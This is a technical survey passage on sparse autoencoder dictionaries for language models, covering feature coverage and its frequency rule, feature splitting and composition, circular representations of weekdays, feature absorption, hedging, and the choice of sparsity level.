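Since the features described so far were hand-picked, Templeton and colleagues also drew 100 features and 100 MLP neurons at random. They ran the automated interpretability test from 2023 on both, using Claude 3 Opus to write and test the descriptions. The features scored significantly higher on average. They were also more specific on the four-point scale, and in a separate manual check of 50 features and 50 neurons, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. This agrees with the result for the one-layer transformer and has the same limitation, that neurons are a weak baseline. A hundred features is also a small sample for judging dictionaries with millions.

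The researchers then checked whether the features merely reproduced neurons from earlier layers, whose outputs all flow into the residual stream. For a random subset of features in the smallest dictionary, they correlated each feature's activation with that of every neuron in every preceding layer. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

According to the critique, 0.3 is surprisingly high, since the best match in its simulation of unrelated random signals was below 0.02. The two readings can both be right. By the approximation used earlier for the Arabic proxy, a neuron that fires on every token where a feature does, and on nine other tokens for each of those, would have a correlation of √(1/10), or about 0.32, with the feature. A neuron for place names could have that relation to a feature for San Francisco. A ceiling of 0.3 therefore rules out neurons that fire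 on nearly the same tokens as the feature, but not neurons that respond to the feature's concept among many others. Unrelated random signals are also a very weak baseline, because features and neurons both respond to the same text.

The remaining 18% of features each had a neuron with a correlation above 0.3, and some may be close to copies of neurons. That is not necessarily a flaw, since a few neurons are monosemantic. But when the researchers inspected a random set of features and their best-matching neurons, they found almost no resemblance in meaning between the two.

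### Why sensitivity was barely measured

Measuring a feature's specificity requires only the passages on which it fires, which the autoencoder identifies automatically, but measuring its sensitivity requires passages that contain the concept, collected without regard to the feature. Templeton and colleagues saw no unbiased way to produce such passages, because texts written for the test may not contain the concept in the forms and proportions found in real text.

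A feature can also seem unreliable because its label is too broad. For example, a feature labeled "brain sciences" might actually stand for discussions of popular books about the brain, and so not activate on a paper about nerve cells. The more abstract the concept, the harder it is to tell an overly broad label from an unreliable feature. The study's only check used Wikipedia sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge, an easy case because each sentence names and describes the bridge.

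Burget points out that one of the study's own examples, a feature labeled "Rwanda", does not seem to fire on the word "Rwanda" at all. Templeton and colleagues say that many of their country features fire on descriptions of the country and not just on its name, so this feature may represent something like "the text is now about Rwanda".

Two months later the team ran the test described earlier, in which three of these four features missed most of the relevant passages. Those three features still ranked in the top 10% of all features by how often they responded. Anthropic had screened 160,000 passages of 128 tokens for each concept, but the Golden Gate Bridge is so rare in ordinary text that too few passages were about it to test the fourth feature.

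### London boroughs and the frequency rule

To measure how many concepts the dictionaries covered, Templeton and colleagues gave the model short phrases, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token of each. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature from its examples, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. The description "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would narrowly qualify, while "mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

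By this test, only about 60% of London's boroughs had a feature in the largest dictionary, though the model can list all of them when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. The test may miss some features, because a borough's feature could be the sixth most active or have a poor description, but it would have to miss features for about 40% of the boroughs to explain the whole gap.

Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often its name appeared in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose names that are single words with few other meanings, and estimated how often each one appeared by searching text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Common elements nearly always had a feature, while rare ones did not. In all four categories, the larger dictionaries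 had features for rarer concepts.

The point at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature followed a simple rule. If a dictionary has N live features, the threshold is a frequency slightly below

1 / N

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live features, so this frequency is slightly less than one token in 12 million, or about 83 mentions per billion tokens. A city mentioned 1,000 times per billion tokens would very probably have a feature, and one mentioned 10 times probably would not. When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of live features, the three curves roughly coincided, rising smoothly from near zero to near one. Dead features don't add coverage, so the number of live features matters more than the total of 34 million.

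By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, some 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may also need a certain number of examples of each concept to learn a feature for it, in which case the training data must grow in proportion to N. Training with 83 times the features and 83 times the data would take about 6,900 times as much computation.

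They speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, which states that the nth most common item in a list, such as the words of a language, has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If an autoencoder learns features for the most common concepts first, then a dictionary with ten times as many live features would include concepts about ten times rarer, which matches the rule. Autoencoders also favor common features in artificial data, where researchers know the right answer.

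The rule is based on four categories of concrete nouns, and nobody has tested it near a billion features. A concept could lack a feature because it was rare in the model's training data, so that the model represents it poorly, or because it was rare in the autoencoder's training data. The two datasets were very similar, so the study can't separate these explanations. A commenter on the critique reports training an autoencoder only on chess data and finding only chess features. If the autoencoder's data determine which features it learns, training it on text rich in a particular concept would be an easy way to get a feature for that concept.

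The reconstruction can also still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The borough result therefore shows only that many concepts have no single feature in the dictionary, which matters for anyone hoping to look a concept up.

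This possibility also affects estimates of how many features remain to be found. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah noted that the dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, while the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighborhood contains at least a hundred such places, and each place has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. Olah compared these rare features to dark matter and thought that some might be effectively impossible to find. The comparison depends on each coffee shop having its own direction, rather than being represented by a combination of features for coffee, small businesses and a street.

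### San Francisco at three sizes

The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. It splits into two more specific features in the middle dictionary and 11 in the largest. The researchers traced the split by comparing feature directions across dictionaries, which is possible because all three describe the same residual stream.

Features with similar directions generally had related meanings. The features nearest the Golden Gate Bridge feature included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye were farther still. This fits the earlier conjecture that larger dictionaries divide clusters of similar directions.

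Enlarging the dictionary added new features as well as splitting existing ones. The two larger dictionaries contain a group of earthquake features in this neighborhood, and the smallest has no corresponding features nearby. The number of San Francisco features also depends on the size of the dictionary, so there is no more reason to think that the model itself uses 11 than that it uses 2.

The critique raises a different worry, that features might not reappear at all in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues listed 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary, and the critique found counterparts for only seven of them in the list from the largest. But the researchers selected those lists from millions of features, so the comparison is weak evidence about the dictionaries themselves. A commenter was fairly confident that a proper search would find more matches.

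### The researchers' own account of the limits

Templeton and colleagues regard the lack of a ground truth as a basic obstacle. They can measure how well an autoencoder balances reconstruction against sparsity, but no formula measures whether its features are interpretable and reflect the model's computation. In one experiment, they replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values and so penalizes strong activations less. The standard measures improved, but the features became less interpretable, and the researchers did not know why.

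Anthropic's researchers had tried the tanh penalty because of shrinkage, the L1 penalty's bias toward low feature strengths. They believe shrinkage significantly harms their dictionaries, regardless of the number of features or amount of computation. Other designs handle it better. In a later replication, Anthropic found that Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is, and TopK autoencoders both gave a clearly better balance of error and sparsity than the L1 design. The Sonnet dictionaries are therefore not the best the method can produce.

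The third problem would remain even with a perfect autoencoder. Training puts little pressure on a language model to build a feature within a single layer, so several layers may each contribute a part. The researchers call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary for one MLP layer would capture only that layer's part. The residual stream helps because it sums the outputs of earlier layers, so a feature built across layers 10 to 20 is complete by layer 20. But an autoencoder trained on the stream at layer 15 would miss the contributions of the last five layers, and the feature it learns may be hard to interpret for that reason alone.

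Covering every layer would mean repeating all of this work for each one, or 100 times in Burget's example of a model with 100 layers. Templeton and colleagues estimate that even the layer they studied probably has orders of magnitude more features than they found. They expect that finding all the features in all the layers with current methods would take much more computation than training the model.

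## Dictionary features broken into smaller features

A feature can have one clear meaning and still not be a basic unit of the model. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. They also saw similar families for "a", "of" and full stops. A feature for "the" in physics is easy to label, but it seems to combine two simpler things, a word and a subject.

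### Local and compositional codes

A local code has a separate unit for each combination, such as the word "the" in a physics text. A compositional code has one unit for "the" and another for physics, and both are active on that token. With 100 common words and 100 subjects, a local code would need 10,000 units, with one active on each token. A compositional code would need 200, with two active.

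A local code, which has a separate feature for a word in each context, is sometimes sensible. For example, "die" is an article in German and a verb in English, and the two uses share little but their spelling. But "the" has the same function in physics as in mathematics, so Bricken and colleagues did not expect to find separate features for it in the two fields. They considered two explanations for why they did.

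The first explanation is that the transformer uses a compositional code and the autoencoder rewrites it as a local one. The L1 penalty encourages this because it is smaller for a single entry representing a pair that occurs together than for two separate entries. Designs that limit the number of active features also favor merging, which reduces two active features to one. A small dictionary has no room for 10,000 combinations and must represent the parts instead, but a large dictionary can hold many combinations. If this explanation is right, a better training method might recover the parts.

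The second explanation is that the transformer itself has a local code, because such a code gives sharper predictions. Separate units for "the" and physics can only add their effects on the next token's score. Suppose the score of the physics term "Lagrangian" should rise by 5 after "the" in physics text, but not after "the" elsewhere or after other words in physics text. If the two units add a and b to the score, the last two cases require a = b = 0, but then the score doesn't rise in the first case either. The compromise with the smallest squared error over the three cases is a = b = 5/3, which adds 3.3 where 5 is right and 1.7 in each of the two cases where 0 is right. A single unit for "the" in physics text can get all three right. An MLP neuron can act as this unit because, with a suitable threshold, it fires only when both inputs are present.

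Bricken and colleagues believe the second explanation is at least partly true, but the tokens that these features promote aren't enough to settle the question. In a one-layer transformer, the effect of a direction on the scores is roughly the sum of the effects of its parts. Their feature for "the" in machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", but an entry that merely added a "the" direction to a machine learning direction would also promote nouns from machine learning. Settling the question requires knowing whether the entry contains anything beyond the sum of those two directions.

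### Moving features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed two methods for testing whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units. They define canonical units as a set that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members can be divided further).

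Their first method, stitching, compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features (expansion factors of 1 to 128). They then added a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

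Testing every combination of features would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. They classed a feature as novel if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary, because such features usually reduced the error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. Where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher.

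The remaining features represent information that the smaller dictionary already captured. Leask and colleagues swapped these in groups, removing the similar features from the smaller dictionary as they inserted the new ones. They could turn each dictionary into the next larger one, from 768 features up to 12,288, by adding the novel features and then swapping the others. Adding novel features raised the number of features active per token, while swapping usually lowered it. Both steps reduced the error on average.

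Some features swapped in from the larger dictionary resembled several features in the smaller one. If larger dictionaries only split features, each would resemble a single broader feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each color and one for each shape, and turn on two for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each colored shape, and turn on only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no additional information.

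Stitching is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, since adding the missing features improves the reconstruction. The evidence that some features are composed of others is weaker so far, because a direction can resemble two others without being composed of them in the model.

### A dictionary of feature directions

The second method is to look for the parts that make up each feature. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, or meta-features, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

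The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether other features' meta-features also made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were features chosen at random, so the test shows that the meta-features broadly fit their feature, but not whether they could distinguish Einstein from another physicist.

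The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Replacing each meta-feature's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary dictionary and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So a small dictionary trained on the model's activations contains much the same features as one trained on the directions of a large dictionary.

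But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The other 45% could be noise, parts for which the meta-SAE had no entry, or something specific to each feature. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a model needs more than those three parts to tell him apart from Einstein. The capital E might help, but so might a component specific to Einstein.

Features may also share parts because, as Bricken and colleagues suggested, features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. Even a dedicated Einstein unit would promote much of what the scientist unit promotes, so its direction would lean toward the scientist direction. A meta-SAE would therefore find a scientist component whether or not the model assembles Einstein from parts. The experiment shows that large dictionaries have a reusable internal structure, but it does not settle whether the model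 does this assembly. There is also no more reason to consider the meta-features atomic, since the size of their dictionary was a choice too.

### Training features to resist decomposition

If merged features are a fault of training, a different training method might avoid them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained both dictionaries at once and penalized the main one whenever the meta-SAE could rebuild its directions easily. The penalty for each feature is

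exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

where d is the feature's direction, d̂ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ sets how close the two must be to count as easy. The penalty is near 1 when the reconstruction is almost perfect and near 0 when it fails.

On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 features, this reduced the average correlation between features' firings by 7.5%. In an automated test of the features' descriptions, the mean score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But replacing the model's activations with reconstructions raised its prediction loss slightly more than with an ordinary dictionary, by 3.1% compared with 2.5%.

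These gains are modest, and only 51.6% of the features scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary dictionary. Levinson's examples are also not clear-cut. An ordinary feature for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too". The new dictionary correctly separated the two senses, but the descriptions of the replacement features scored 0.68 and 0.17, lower than the original's 0.73.

The strongest version of the penalty made feature activations more correlated and reconstruction much worse. Levinson attributes this to the penalty pushing directions apart even when they were similar for good reason. This suggests that some overlap between directions reflects the structure of the data and should not be removed. Levinson also grants that Einstein may deserve a dictionary entry even if the concept can be broken into smaller features.

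*C²R* (2026) describes another training method and reports that it produces less composition than two standard designs. The paper measures composition by how similar each feature's direction is to that of its nearest neighbor. This measure can't distinguish a merged feature from an indivisible one whose direction is similar to another feature's.

### Concepts arranged in circles

The parts of a feature discussed so far have been directions, but some concepts may have no one-dimensional parts that make sense separately. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional representation irreducible if it can't be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might. Exact tests rarely apply to real data, so the researchers measured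 how close each candidate came to meeting this definition.

They used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. If a concept occupies a plane, a dictionary will probably cover it with several features whose directions are similar. The researchers therefore grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shape. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group. The months and the years of the 20th century did the same in two others. Among 1,000 groups ranked by the irreducibility measures, the group for days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th.

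A circle in a plot might play no part in the computation, so Engels and colleagues tested two larger models on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did much better on the equivalent questions about months. They then moved an activation's position on the circle to that of a different day and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day, so the later layers needed almost nothing except the position on the circle.

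GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and they could not tell whether multidimensional concepts are rare or their method misses most of them.

Entry strengths cannot go below zero, so a dictionary needs at least three entries to reach every point on a circle around the origin, but it can use many more. If activations fill the circle evenly, an evenly spaced set of entries works equally well after any rotation, so there is no reason to call one set the true features.

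### How many entries a circle can absorb

More entries do lower the penalty, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Place n entries evenly around a circle of radius 1. A point exactly on an entry has a penalty of 1. A point halfway between two neighbors needs both, and for a perfect reconstruction their strengths add up to

1 / cos(180°/n)

This is 1.41 for 4 entries, 1.08 for 8 and 1.009 for 24. Going from 4 entries to 8 therefore saves up to 0.33, but everything beyond 24 saves less than 0.01. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this when they trained autoencoders on points from a circle. The autoencoders covered it with ever narrower features, like tiles, and the total loss kept falling slightly for dozens of entries. (A manifold, in this literature, is a curved shape with few dimensions.)

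Small savings can add up when the shape is common. An autoencoder gains by putting its next entry wherever that lowers the average loss most, and a tiny improvement on a shape present in a tenth of all tokens can outweigh perfect reconstruction of a concept found once in a billion. Michaud and colleagues modeled this as a problem of allocation. They assumed that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a shape with n entries falls as 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

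N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a shape of this kind and every other concept needed one entry. A dictionary of 100 million entries found 3 million concepts, so about 97 million entries went to that one shape.

The same study gives a strong reason to doubt that this happens in practice. In the first experiment, every point on the circle was the same distance from the center. When Michaud and colleagues let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept could be more or less strongly present, tiling stopped early. The autoencoders used about two entries per dimension, one for each end of each axis, and further entries brought almost no gain. Distance from the center also varies in the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found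 in GPT-2.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Tiling should produce many features with almost identical directions, but they found few. In one dictionary they examined more closely, the near-identical neighbors were all dead features. They leave open whether real autoencoders waste entries on this scale, since nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes that models use.

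In a larger model, dictionaries seem to split concepts in a way that falls between one feature per dimension and an ever-growing number of features that each cover a small region. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five autoencoder designs on Llama 3.1 8B with expansion factors of 8 and 16. They counted how many features it took to rebuild the shapes of concepts such as temperature, color and years. Averaged over the shapes and designs, the count was well above the number of dimensions, and the features overlapped, so several partly redundant ones fired for the same value. For years, some features fired on a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Together, these features form a compositional code for the year, even though the dictionaries were trained under the sparsity pressure that is supposed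 to favor local codes.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

The weekday circle is now a less certain example of a continuous shape. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the representation slightly toward Monday and "very late" shifts it toward Wednesday, as though the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on three models and concluded that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

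In Llama 3.1 8B, moving an activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer barely changed the output near each weekday but changed it quickly in between. The same steps at a layer close to the output produced a smoother change, which may explain why earlier experiments at late layers had suggested a continuous ring.

The researchers also looked for anything the model might store between the days. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most, but an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left the day uncertain between Monday and Tuesday, the activation moved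 toward the center of the circle and stayed in line with one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the gaps between days were also mostly empty once the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

If this is right, a dictionary with one feature per weekday would describe the states well, and there would be no continuous ring to tile. The dictionary would still omit the order of the days, which the arithmetic experiments suggest the model uses. The result may not extend to other shapes, since weekdays are discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave color and other continuous concepts for later work.

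### Choosing a resolution

These results make it hard to say what the correct number of features is. For colored shapes, it could be six or nine, depending on whether the model uses the combinations. For temperature, there may be no correct number. Bricken and colleagues allowed for this possibility in 2023.

The training objective can reward splitting a feature even when there are no smaller features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case in which a dictionary of 1,000 random entries has a lower total loss than the best possible two-entry dictionary. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives several such oddities, including endless splitting, from the objective alone. A feature that keeps splitting as the dictionary grows is therefore weak evidence that the model has finer units.

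One reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Zhang and Wang argue that whether features and concepts match one to one depends on a list of concepts at a stated level of detail. If there are fewer features than concepts on the list, some concepts are missing or share a feature, and if there are more, some features are unused or redundant. On this view, whether a dictionary is monosemantic depends on what it is used for. The "the in physics" feature can count as monosemantic for someone studying scientific prose but not for someone studying grammar.

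Choosing a dictionary size to suit the task is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that the dictionary lists the model's own parts. It also relies on trial and error, since neither stitching nor meta-SAEs indicate which size a task needs. A wrong choice can matter. For example, an Einstein feature works well for finding mentions of Einstein in a set of documents, but turning it up to make a model write about Einstein may also produce more text about Germany, because the feature's direction represents both.

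Bhalla and colleagues propose interpreting features in groups instead of changing the dictionary's size. They grouped features by which ones fire together or exclude one another, and recovered the shapes for temperature, color and political leaning without specifying those concepts in advance. They also found a group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. In their comparison, grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several shapes blur the boundaries between groups.

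Groups of features may also be more stable than individual features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that do not recur when an autoencoder is retrained still together occupy much the same region of the activation space. We would expect this if several sets of features can describe that region equally well.

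## Features that fail to fire on part of their concept

Researchers can rarely list what a feature misses, because most concepts have no complete list of cases to check it against. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies features for the first letter of a word, which is known for every token made of English letters. Researchers can therefore find any word that a "starts with S" feature misses.

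### Silent on "short"

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished one. They recorded the residual stream at the word in the unfinished example and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and its weights define a direction for the letter. They tested the probes on words not used in training.

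For each letter, they then found the feature whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, roughly 7 or 28 times the width of the stream. In every dictionary, the letter features were less accurate than the probes.

In one of the smaller dictionaries, feature 6510 looks like a clean "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity, of 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on the token "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction. That is about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar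 amount of the S direction.

To test whether the model uses this, the researchers ablated each feature on "short" and measured the score of the correct letter relative to the average of the other 25. Ablating feature 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and no other feature's effect came close to 0.5. When they removed the S component from feature 1085's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption, because the feature for one word has absorbed the letter information that the general feature should carry.

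As with Einstein and the scientist direction, the model's own representation of "short" might point partly along the S direction, and the ablation can't rule this out. But the probes work on words they were not trained on, so the activations contain a shared direction for each letter, which a dictionary could also use for "short".

### One active feature instead of two

The sparsity penalty gives the autoencoder a reason not to. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", at right angles and each of length one. The child, w, never occurs without its parent, s. The activation is s for other S words and s + w for "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both cases perfectly:

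| Dictionary directions | Strengths on another S word | Strengths on "short" | L0 on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| s and s + w | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The second dictionary uses one fewer active feature whenever "short" appears. Its encoder row for the S feature is s − w, which keeps the feature off for "short" because the row's dot product with s + w is 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose a million tokens include 80,000 S words, of which 1,000 are "short". The two features fire a total of 81,000 times in the first dictionary and 80,000 times in the second, with no loss of accuracy.

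Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which absorption can have any degree δ from 0 to 1. The encoder rows are s − δw and w, and the dictionary directions are s and w + δs. On "short" the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the L1 penalty on "short" is 2 − δ, so training can keep lowering the loss until absorption is complete. The proof lets the second direction's length exceed one, which Bricken and colleagues did not allow. Even if the length is fixed at one, full absorption lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41.

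The researchers also trained an autoencoder on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only with another, the autoencoder showed absorption in that pair and still recovered the other two. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but they limit how many features can be active on each token. Absorption leaves room under that limit for another feature, which can reduce the error. BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit across a batch of tokens, showed the same pattern.

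Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers varied the parent's strength, the child feature could not always supply the right amount of the parent, so the parent feature stayed weakly active as a correction. The parent feature fired at only 0.22 when both true features had strength 1, and it did not fire when the parent's true strength fell to 0.75. Partial absorption may therefore explain some weak activations on text that fits the feature's label perfectly.

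### How often it happens

Harmless splits, such as separate features for words starting with "L" and "l", should not count as absorption. To identify splits, Chanin and colleagues added features to a small classifier one at a time and treated a letter as split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's features fired. They counted a word as absorbed if ablating one other feature had an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next-largest effect, and that feature's direction had a similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

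They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries, wider ones and those with fewer active features had higher absorption rates, with no obvious pattern across layers. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report an absorption rate of 0.49 for a Gemma 2 2B BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 features and an average of 40 active per token.

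The measure probably underestimates absorption of letters, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the letter information. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a measure of partial absorption and extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2.

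But first letters may be an unusually bad case. Thousands of words start with S, and each could have its own feature that absorbs the letter. A miss rate near one half for letters does not mean that a feature for brain science misses half its cases.

### Why tests of specificity cannot see it

A test of specificity checks the tokens on which a feature fires. A feature for words that begin with S could therefore get a perfect score even if it failed to fire on half of them. Reading examples from every activation level doesn't reveal the problem, because a word the feature misses, such as "short", appears at none of those levels.

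Automated interpretability tests include text on which the feature is off, but that text seldom contains the tokens on which the feature should have fired. The 2023 version scored each feature on 540 tokens. If "short" makes up one token in 10,000, a random sample of that size has about a 5% chance of containing it, and even then one missed token would barely change the score.

Comparing dictionaries by specificity alone can favor those whose features miss more of their concepts. In the first-letter study, dictionaries with few active features tended to have letter features with high specificity and low sensitivity, while those with many active features tended to show the reverse. Absorption was also more common in the sparser dictionaries. Such gaps are hard to guess from a feature's label. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on the prefix "al-" looks like the same fault, and Bricken and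 colleagues found it only by examining Arabic text on which the feature was off.

### Dictionaries too narrow for their concepts

Absorption requires a feature for the child concept. When the dictionary has no room for one, a different fault appears. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this fault in *Feature Hedging*, using an autoencoder with a single feature. The data contained a parent concept, present on 25% of inputs, and a child concept, present on a fifth of those inputs and no others.

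If the feature points exactly along the parent, the squared error is 0 when the parent occurs alone and 1 when the child occurs with it, an average of 0.05 over all inputs. Tilting the feature toward the child, until the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's, raises the error for the parent alone to about 0.05 but lowers the error for the two together to about 0.55, so the average falls to 0.038. The autoencoder learned almost exactly this mixture, with a child component about a quarter the size of the parent's. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent the mixing, because the mixed feature fires on the same inputs as a pure one.

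Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy between concepts. When two concepts tend to occur together, the feature for one may pick up some of the other, though a strong enough L1 penalty can stop it. When they tend to occur apart, the feature picks up a negative component of the other, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. Almost every concept in language is correlated with some others, so the researchers expect hedging to be normal in dictionaries for language models.

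To test whether features carry parts of concepts that lack their own feature, researchers trained dictionaries of different widths on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 features to each and continued training. They compared the result with a copy that had the same further training but no new features. If an old feature had been carrying part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should move away from the new one's. In one case, where they added just one feature, the new feature responded to the style files that web pages load. The old feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files.

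Measured hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, which is less than twice the width of the residual stream. It fell as the dictionaries grew but did not reach zero at 65,536 features. Part of the decline may come from the measure, which averages over all the old features. Adding 64 features to a dictionary of 128 will affect many of the old ones, but when 64 are added to a dictionary of 65,536, most old features have no related feature among the new ones.

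### Too few active features

Limiting the number of active features can cause similar mixing, even when the dictionary has an entry for every concept. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At 18 it learned many of them but mixed others, and at 5 every learned feature was a mixture.

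The mixed features learned at an L0 of 5 reconstructed the data better than the true features did under the same limit, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. When eleven features are present but only five may be active, each active feature can reduce the error by also representing some of the features that usually occur with it. Researchers often compare dictionaries by reconstruction error at a fixed L0, which would lead them to reject the correct one. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an autoencoder from the exact solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution.

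The researchers suggest checking the average similarity between pairs of feature directions, which doesn't require knowing the true features. Mixed features share components, so their directions are more alike. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Small classifiers built from the features also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low.

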